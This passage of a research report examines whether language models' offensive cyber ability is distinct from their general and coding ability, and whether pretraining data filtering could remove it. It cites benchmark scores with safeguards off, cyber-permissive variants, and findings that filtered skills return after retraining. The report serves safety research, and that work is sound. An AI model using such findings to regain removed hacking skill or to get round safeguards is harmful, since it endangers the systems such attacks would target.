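A gap of 0.9 ECI points predicts that Mythos 5 should lead by 0.2–0.4 in log-odds on hacking tests.

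| Test (safeguards off) | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Mythos 5's lead over Opus 5 (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, any success | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% | 0.04 |
| Firefox, at least partial control | 68.8% | 87.2% | 90.0% | 0.3 |
| ExploitBench, share of capabilities | 40% | 70% | 78% | 0.4 |
| CyScenarioBench, nine challenges | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% | 0.6 |
| Firefox, working exploit | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% | 1.9 |

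General ability can explain most of the rows, but not the last one, where the lead is at least five times the predicted size. OSS-Fuzz shows the same split. Mythos 5 and Opus 5 found flaws about equally often, but Mythos 5 built complete exploits for 13 targets and Opus 5 for only 4. Anthropic concludes that Opus 5 is almost as good as Mythos 5 at identifying vulnerabilities but worse at developing exploits.

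In AISI's tests, an early version of Opus 5 completed "The Last Ones" in 8 of 10 attempts and did about as well overall as Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview. On "Doing Life", a similar range with basic defences such as antivirus software on every machine, it reached step 22 of 23, one further than any earlier model, but completed fewer steps on average than the two Mythos models. Its weakness therefore seems to be in turning a flaw into a finished exploit, and seems to have little effect on attacks that move through a network using outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords.

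This is the clearest sign in any of these cases of a skill that general scores don't predict, and the skill is narrower than "cyber". But the cause is uncertain. In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi attributes the model's weakness in offence partly to Anthropic avoiding relevant training. However, Anthropic also said it hadn't explicitly trained Mythos Preview to hack, so a lack of training can't explain why Mythos 5 is stronger than Opus 5 unless Mythos 5 received training that its predecessor didn't. The Mythos models could also differ in size from Opus 5, and the many steps in a finished exploit would magnify a modest difference. If the true ECI gap were 4 or 5 points, which the intervals allow, general ability could explain most of the Firefox result, but then Mythos 5 should have led by much more on the other tests.

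Opus 5 also supports Anthropic's claim that hacking skill is a by-product. Across the ExploitBench runs, Opus 4.8 achieved arbitrary code execution twice and Opus 5 did so 99 times. If Anthropic's account of the training is accurate, that increase came without deliberate security training.

### Beam

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the first release from Reflection, which develops open-weight models. The report's introduction says that Reflection filtered harmful content and personal information out of the pretraining data. If the filter had covered hacking material, Beam would be a large open model whose developer had tried to keep it from gaining cyber ability during pretraining.

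The details don't support that reading. The section on safety filtering lists the removal of duplicates, personal data, and sexually explicit or similar content. None of these steps would remove exploit code or accounts of past attacks. Reflection leaves "tailored proactive detection for individual harms" to future models.

Other choices probably raised Beam's cyber ability. Reflection found that the quality filters commonly applied to web text would have removed 80–88% of the tokens in its technical collections, about 1.8 trillion in all, so it designed separate filters to keep them. Many security write-ups are technical web pages, so this pipeline may well have kept more of them than a standard one would. Code makes up 35% of Beam's pretraining mixture, and science and mathematics another 24%. Later stages trained the model on software engineering and command-line use, the neighbouring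 skills in the coding-or-agentic hypothesis.

Reflection rates Beam's offensive cyber risk as "Limited", meaning the model doesn't materially expand the threat compared with similar open-weight models. This rating covers marginal risk, so it doesn't show whether Beam is better or worse at hacking than its general ability would predict. If a filter had removed much of its hacking skill, Beam should do clearly worse than open models of the same general ability. Similar performance would be mild evidence against a strong filtering effect.

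Small tests can't detect a moderate effect. If a model solves 9 of 14 challenges, for example, its true success rate could be anywhere from 35% to 87%. That range spans 2.5 in log-odds, or at least 6 ECI points. Easy challenges make differences even harder to detect, because models of quite different ability can all solve most of them.

A low cyber score could also reflect Beam's training to refuse harmful requests, because a hacking exercise resembles one. In Reflection's own safety tests, which cover many kinds of harm, Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and complied with only 81.5% of harmless ones.

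Comparing Beam with an unfiltered version would solve most of these problems. The two models would have the same architecture, training run and post-training, and differ only in the text removed, so the difference between their scores would exclude the effects of everything they share. Without that comparison, nobody can tell whether filtering lowered Beam's cyber scores, or whether it also lowered its coding scores.

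Such a twin could be smaller than Beam. Reflection already tests every change to its training data on a series of smaller models, from about 300 million to 6 billion active parameters, before using it in the full run. It could train one series with security text and one without, and compare how well each learns to predict security writing and ordinary code. Models that small probably couldn't complete a realistic attack, but they wouldn't need to for Rathi and Radford's measure, which is the extra computing power needed to recover a skill.

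### Variants that permit more

Some developers offer security professionals a version of a model that blocks fewer requests. If that version scores higher on hacking tests, it might be better at hacking, or it might only refuse less often.

Anthropic (2026) says on its Transparency Hub that Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.1 are the same model with different levels of safeguards. Any difference between their results on a hacking test therefore comes from the safeguards. Fable 5.1 is generally available, while Mythos 5.1 is restricted to trusted-access programmes and a security product. Sharing a model also avoids a problem with the earlier Mythos models, because a general score for Fable 5.1 also applies to Mythos 5.1, provided the safeguards don't interfere with the general tests.

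The permissive version still refuses most coding requests that break Anthropic's rules, such as writing malware, because removing the external classifiers doesn't remove the refusals it learned in training. Anthropic ran its models without product safeguards on 61 of these requests, ten times each. Mythos 5.1 refused 88.5% of the time, compared with 81.0% for Opus 5.5 and 85.2% for Sonnet 5.5.

GPT-5.5-Cyber, OpenAI's cyber-permissive variant of GPT-5.5, should be compared with ordinary GPT-5.5 with its filters off, which exploited 120 flaws in ExploitGym. Almost any variant would beat the filtered version, which exploited none. On a benchmark of this size, chance alone could easily produce a difference of 20 flaws between two equally able models, so a variant would need to exploit about 150 before the gain clearly reflected ability. To show a gain specific to cyber ability, it would also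 need to do no better on coding tests, since otherwise the extra training might have made it a better programmer.

Open models tuned on security data are better experiments in principle, because anyone can run the tuned model and the base model in the same harness. A useful comparison would score both on several cyber tests from different organisations, several coding and agentic tests, and a general index. If the tuned model did better only on capture-the-flag tasks, that would be weak evidence of a separate cyber factor, because a model trained on solutions to old contests may have learnt the format more than the skill. If it also did better on exploitation tests and network ranges while its coding scores stayed the same, that would be hard to explain without a cyber-specific component.

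GLM-5.3 is the closest existing case because it differs from GLM-5.2 only in post-training. Its coding and exploitation scores both rose, so the comparison doesn't separate the two skills. The percentage gains are on different benchmarks, so they don't show which skill improved more.

### What each case supports

| Case | General-only | Coding-or-agentic | Cyber-specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 against Opus 4.6 | Fits, given the wide ECI intervals | Slightly against: coding improved, but CyberGym stayed flat | Slightly for on CyberGym and ExploitGym, against on Firefox |
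| Opus 4.8 with and without classifiers | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence |
| Opus 5 against Mythos 5 | Fits finding flaws, but not finishing exploits | Fits only if exploits need a coding skill that the tests miss | Fits, but only for building exploits |
| Beam | Fits | Fits | Untested without a twin |
| Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence |
| GLM-5.3 against GLM-5.2 | Fits | Fits | Possible, if exploitation rose by more than coding predicts |

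Opus 4.7 is the only model whose developer has said it tried to change cyber ability alone, and it is unclear from the scores whether the attempt worked. Opus 5 has a larger and more consistent gap, but no known intervention behind it. Anthropic could probably settle the question for Opus 4.7 by publishing scores it already has from before and after the attempted reduction.

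## What a cyber factor would and would not imply for data filtering

Factor analysis describes how existing models differ from one another, whereas filtering changes what one model learns. If hacking tests share a component of their own, it doesn't follow that a developer could remove it by leaving security text out of the pretraining data. If they don't, it doesn't follow that filtering would fail.

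### One dimension, two explanations

Epoch AI distinguishes two possible reasons why a single dimension accounts for so much of the variation between models. In the "deep" world, developers can improve a model only by raising one underlying ability. In the "contingent" world, each ability needs its own work, but the abilities still rise together because customers want models that can do many things and developers pay for the work on all of them.

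AI abilities have looked separate at some times and general at others. AlphaGo played the board game Go better than any human but could do nothing else. Early large language models were trained only to predict fairly unselected web text, yet they beat specialised systems on many language tasks.

The deep and contingent worlds can produce almost the same table of scores. Suppose developers differ mainly in how much money they have, and all divide it in the same proportions among science, programming and hacking. The richest developer will have the best model at all three, even if progress in one skill does nothing for the others. An analyst would find one strong factor and no cyber factor, as in the deep world. But if a developer stopped all its work on hacking, its model would lose the skill only in the contingent world.

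Epoch AI leans slightly towards the contingent world because Anthropic has concentrated on agentic coding and its models have not turned out exceptional at advanced mathematics. Heavy spending on specialised training environments might be stronger evidence, though skills learned there could still generalise well. Epoch AI suggests testing whether scores on an unusual benchmark that no developer has trained for follow general capability. This is difficult because outsiders don't know what the models saw in training. Hacking would be a poor choice for this test because the web contains so much security text.

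That shared text is the main reason why a missing cyber factor says little about filtering. The general-only equation can be extended to include it:

score = (λ + μ × *t*) × *g* + *e*

Here *t* is the amount of security text in a model's pretraining data, and μ is how much each unit of that text adds to the loading of cyber ability on general capability *g*. If every developer starts from much the same web pages, *t* is about 1 for all of them. A total loading of 0.9 could mean that λ is 0.9 and the text adds nothing, or that λ is 0.3 and the text adds the other 0.6. We can't distinguish the two cases using existing models, because the line through their scores is the same in both. Filtering out all the security text would leave the loading at 0.9 in the first case but cut it to 0.3 in the second.

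In the school example, every pupil has the same physics teacher, so the teacher creates no physics factor, but removing the teacher would still lower physics marks. Likewise, a cyber factor appears when models differ in something that matters for hacking. A filter's effect on hacking ability depends on how much the removed text contributes to that ability, whether or not models differ in how much of that text they were trained on.

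### Biology, where filtering separated what the scores had not

In biology, hazardous knowledge rises with general ability among ordinary models, as *Safetywashing* found with the WMDP questions. That correlation didn't mean the two were inseparable, because *Deep Ignorance* removed hazardous knowledge by filtering the training data without removing general ability.

*Deep Ignorance* trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion tokens of a mixture with more instructive and specialised material. Every model had the same architecture and training settings, so the paper can attribute differences between them to the filter, which is not possible when comparing commercial models.

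The filter flags any document that contains at least two of 6,178 technical terms, which a language model extracted from papers on subjects related to biological threats. The strong version discards every flagged document (8.4% of documents in the first stage and 9.4% in the second). The weak version does the same in the first stage, but in the second it uses a small classifier to check the flagged documents and keeps about half of them. Even the version of the pipeline that used the most compute added less than 1% to the compute needed for training.

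The test questions come from WMDP's biology section and cover knowledge that is a proxy for dangerous expertise but not dangerous itself. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the full set right, so the researchers used two stricter subsets. One leaves out questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In the other, the model is given each option separately, and the one it gives the highest probability counts as its answer. Random guessing gets about 25% on both.

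| Test | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biothreat proxy, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Biothreat proxy, options not shown together | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| Average of MMLU and three other general tests | 56.0% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

The weak filter removed half of the unfiltered model's margin over guessing on the first test and 84% of it on the second, and lowered the MMLU score by 0.1 points. The strong filter reduced the second test score to the level of guessing. It also lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points, but that drop may be noise, since one of the general tests moved by 7 points between the unfiltered and weakly filtered models. If an analyst added these filtered models to a score matrix of ordinary models, the filtered models would have large negative residuals in biology, and a biology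 factor could appear where there had been none.

Anthropic found a smaller effect of the same kind. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, trained pairs of models with and without text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Filtering out this text lowered accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, a third of the way to the 25% expected from guessing, with no significant loss in general knowledge, prose or code. More aggressive filtering mainly hurt performance in ordinary chemistry and biology.

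Even where filtering works, it only makes a skill harder to restore. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* withstood 10,000 steps of retraining, or about 300 million tokens. The paper acknowledges that this is not a very large amount, since an attacker who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. Attackers are more likely to be held back by a lack of good training material. WMDP reports spending over $200,000 on its datasets and questions, even though these are fairly harmless. Developers can also do more than filter. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) interleaved ordinary training on filtered text with steps that push the model away from medical knowledge. A 1-billion-parameter model trained this way needed more than 20 times as much retraining text to recover as one that was only filtered.

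### Filtering single tokens

Rathi and Radford studied how the effect of filtering changes with model size. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web text, with medicine as the knowledge to remove and biology as the related knowledge to keep. Their classifier identifies individual medical tokens from the words on both sides, because a word like "virus" can be a medical term or a computer security term. In one version, the model reads the marked tokens but never learns to predict them. In the other, a placeholder replaces them.

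The 7000-fold slowdown mentioned at the start is for replacing tokens in the largest model. An unfiltered model would need only 1/7000 of the computing power used to train that model to predict medical text equally well. Removing whole documents gave a slowdown of only about 30-fold. The largest filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Token filtering slightly reduced performance in biology and did not affect other subjects.

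Both kinds of filtering had more effect on larger models. The filtered models still improved at medicine as they grew, but more slowly than unfiltered ones, as the extended equation predicts if μ is large. So a benchmark's loading on general capability depends partly on the training data. In Ilić and Gignac's data, health scores were almost indistinguishable from scores on unrelated subjects, yet Rathi and Radford's filtering reduced medical ability.

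### Why finding a cyber factor wouldn't be enough

Finding a cyber factor would not show that data filtering could remove it, because whatever makes the hacking scores correlate may not come from pretraining text.

Reinforcement learning is one candidate. *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026), a blog post its author calls highly speculative, suggests that Mythos Preview was probably the first model to receive serious reinforcement learning on cyberattacks. Hacking suits this training because checking that an attack worked is far easier than devising it, and plenty of existing software is available to practise on. Anthropic already had suitable environments from training coding agents and testing its models' cyber skills. The post cites the model's uneven gains, which were huge in cyber, substantial in software engineering and smaller in most other areas.

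This is a weak account of Mythos Preview, because the writer has no inside information and the suggestion contradicts Carlini and colleagues' description of the training. Uneven gains could also appear if scores on some hacking tests rise steeply with general capability. But the same thing can clearly happen in other models. In *CyberFactory*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) further trained an open-weight Qwen 3.5 model on reproducing known flaws, patching them and answering security questions. Its CyberGym score rose by 28.5 points to 58.1%.

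That is a gain of 1.2 in log-odds. At the slopes estimated earlier for cyber tests, a model without this training would need 3–6 more ECI points to match it, or about 2.5–5 months of general progress. Mythos 5's estimated cyber surplus is about 5 months, so post-training alone could plausibly produce a difference of that size. The comparison is generous to post-training because the training task, reproducing known flaws, is also what CyberGym tests. Post-training also has limits. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's gpt-oss specifically for hacking contests, but it still did worse than the company's closed model o3 on risk evaluations.

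Safeguards can produce a cyber factor even when models have the same training text. Fable 5 has classifiers that detect cyber use and route the conversation to Opus 4.8, so Anthropic reports that it performs much like Opus 4.8 on cyber tests, far behind Mythos 5. A pretraining filter did not cause that deficit, and filtering also does not affect factors that arise from an inaccurate general index or from a harness that several hacking tests share.

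Pretraining may also affect how well post-training works. Reinforcement learning works badly if a model almost never succeeds, because it then has little to learn from. *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* argues that software engineering skill gave Mythos Preview enough early successes to get started. If this is right, a model that had never read about hacking could still learn it by practice. If early success depends on security knowledge instead, filtering that knowledge out of the pretraining data would also slow post-training, even though the gap between models became visible only at that stage.

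### From facts about viruses to a skill built on programming

The biology experiments show that a skill can track general capability across models and still be removable, but they didn't test whether hacking is removable. *Deep Ignorance* hypothesizes that filtering works for precise facts that come from only a small part of the training text, and fails for tendencies such as toxic language, which a model can show without any precise knowledge.

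Hacking depends partly on precise facts, such as the details of a particular flaw, the options of a security tool or the internal layout of a piece of software. A model that never read these facts would have to find them out. Woodward and Rogoyski relay a finding that models did worse in phases of an attack with little relevant training data. This suggests that hacking ability depends on what a model was trained on as well as on its general ability, although that data could include examples from post-training.

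The rest of the skill is reading unfamiliar code, guessing how it behaves, testing the guess and fixing what went wrong, which programmers do every day. Bengio and colleagues attribute models' particular strength at finding flaws in public code to the large training datasets available, and note that results with source code don't reliably carry over to attackers who can't see it. The relevant data for this part of hacking is probably ordinary code and discussions about it, which no developer would want to remove.

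Rathi and Radford acknowledge a similar limit. Their classifier looks for text about medicine, so it can miss text that improves a model's medical ability without containing medical knowledge. This hardly mattered in medicine, since the filter worked, but models may learn hacking mostly from such indirect text. They can also learn from small fragments. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some basic French from occasional French phrases in English documents, and explanations of software flaws are similarly scattered through bug reports, release notes and forum answers.

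A cyber filter would also be harder to make precise. The biology blocklist contained only terms that were fairly specific to threat-related papers, yet it removed 8.4% of the web documents. A classifier set to flag documents only when it was at least 50% sure would have removed 0.94%. Judging by that classifier, about eight in nine of the documents the blocklist removed were probably harmless. Their removal had little effect on general test scores, because few general tests depend on specialised biology. But an equally precise list of security terms would remove material from programming text, which makes up a large share of a modern pretraining mixture such as Beam's.

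*Deep Ignorance* did not test the removal of cybersecurity material. It used WMDP's cybersecurity documents as examples of harmless text when training its classifier, so the classifier learned to keep security material. The paper's models are also far too weak to carry out an attack, so they could only be tested on knowledge questions.

The filtered models answered biology questions well when given a passage containing the answer. This limitation of filtering matters little on a multiple-choice test but is serious for an agent that attacks real software, because the agent can read the program's code and documentation, learn from each error message and, with internet access, look up published flaws. Filtering would then mainly remove what the model had memorised.

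Retraining data may also be easier to get for cyber than for biology. Building a good biology dataset takes experts, whereas public databases list thousands of software flaws and a computer can check automatically whether an attempted exploit works. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* disagrees in part, saying that examples of complex attacks on real systems are hard to obtain and that the quality of the available data is uncertain. Both could be true, in which case a filter might delay the return of advanced campaign skills longer than that of skill at exploiting individual known flaws.

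Filtering out cyber data would probably weaken a model's recall of specific security facts more than its skills that draw on programming. How much each contributes to a high score on a test such as ExploitBench is unknown.

### Four combinations and how to tell them apart

Whether a cyber factor exists is a separate question from where hacking skill comes from, so there are four cases. In the table, a filtered twin is a model that differs from another only in that security text was removed from its pretraining data.

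| | Skill comes from pretraining text | Skill comes from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber factor found | Models read different amounts of security text. Filtering should lower hacking scores and mostly spare coding. The gap between models would be present before post-training, and a filtered twin would lose the advantage. | Models had different reinforcement learning, agent training, safeguards or tools. Filtering should do little. The gap would appear only after post-training, or disappear with safeguards off and the same harness for every model. |
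| No cyber factor found | Models read much the same security text, as with biology. Filtering could work well although nothing in the scores suggested it. A filtered twin would do worse at hacking than its general and coding scores predict. | Hacking follows from programming and reasoning, or all developers add similar security training later. Filtering should do little unless it also removes ordinary code. A filtered twin would score as predicted, or its hacking and coding scores would fall together. |

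The columns matter more for filtering than the rows. More models and better factor analysis can show which row applies, but some of the comparisons that would identify the column require new models. Running every model without safeguards and in the same harness can rule out two of the causes in the top-right cell. Comparing GLM-5.3 with GLM-5.2 rules out pretraining text as the cause of the gap between them, but doesn't show where their shared skill came from. In the bottom row, identifying the column requires a filtered twin.

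The most useful experiment would test the twins at three stages. After pretraining, researchers could compare how well each predicts security writing and ordinary code, as suggested for Beam. They would then give both models identical general post-training and test them on several hacking and coding tasks. Finally, they would give both the same reinforcement learning on security tasks and test them again. If the filtered twin catches up at that last stage, the filter can't protect an open-weight model from anyone able to repeat the training. If it stays behind, the removed text supplied something that reinforcement learning doesn't easily replace.

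The twins would need to be large enough to attempt real hacking tasks by the second stage, which makes the experiment expensive. It should also include more than one pair. In *Deep Ignorance*, the score on one general test moved by 7 points with no obvious connection to the filter, and if hacking scores vary as much from run to run, a single pair could easily give the wrong answer.

Some models will also get their cyber ability from both pretraining and practice. A model might know from pretraining which kinds of flaw to look for, and have learned through practice to finish an exploit. Opus 5 shows that a model can be better at one of these than the other. A filter might therefore reduce discovery but not exploitation, or the reverse, so the twins should be tested on both.

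### The cost to programmers and defenders

A data filter that weakens a model's hacking ability may also weaken its programming ability. In the invented example at the start of the report, under the coding-or-agentic hypothesis, the two cyber tests had loadings of 0.3 and 0.4 on the coding factor, and the coding test had a loading of 0.5. If a filter weakens hacking only by lowering the coding factor, then lowering that factor by one standard deviation lowers the hacking scores by 0.3 and 0.4 standard deviations and the coding score by 0.5. Under the cyber-specific hypothesis, a precise filter could lower the hacking scores without lowering the coding score.

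Few developers would accept the first trade. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an update on technical safeguards, uses coding as its example of the conflict between safety and usefulness, because strong coding ability is commercially valuable but can also be misused in cyber operations. The biology results are only partly reassuring. Chen and colleagues found no significant loss in code, but code isn't close to weapons knowledge. Heavy filtering hurt only natural science, the nearest harmless subject. Programming is the nearest subject to hacking, so heavy filtering of hacking data might hurt programming ability in the same way.

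Even a filter that spared programming ability would make a model less useful to defenders. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* notes that attack and defence both depend on specialised security tools. Attackers and defenders also use much of the same knowledge. Someone fixing a flaw often has to reproduce it first, to confirm that it is real and that the fix works. A model that had never read about common flaws would probably be worse at spotting them in a code review, and might introduce more of them into its own code. A test of a cyber filter should therefore include patching and secure coding alongside ordinary programming tasks.

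The filtered model might also be worse at judging requests. Rathi and Radford found that models trained without medical tokens could still recognise medical text and learned to refuse medical questions well, but struggled to tell one medical field from another, such as neurology from infectious disease. A model without security knowledge could presumably learn to refuse all security requests, but it might struggle to distinguish an administrator testing a company's own server from someone attacking it.

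Developers could reduce this drawback by removing the knowledge from only some copies of a model. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) reserved a small set of a model's parameters for an unwanted subject. Documents labelled as that subject could update only those parameters, which they deleted after training. Unlabelled documents on the subject also tended to update the reserved parameters, so the method tolerates labelling errors better than filtering does. In a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia, it removed more biology knowledge than filtering did for the same damage to other subjects, and slowed general learning by 6%. Recovering the biology knowledge took 92 million tokens of retraining, the same as after the strictest filter, compared with 13 million after a standard method of removing knowledge from a finished model.

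A developer could in principle keep the complete model for vetted security teams and publish a version with the reserved parameters removed. This would work only if security knowledge ended up in those parameters, as biology knowledge did. That is doubtful for the parts of hacking that are also ordinary programming.

Providers of closed models have a simpler option. Since filtered models can use information in their prompts, *Deep Ignorance* suggests that a provider could train on filtered text and give only trusted users, such as security teams, access to a database of the missing knowledge. The provider of an open-weight model can't restrict access this way, because anyone who downloads the model can supply the documents.
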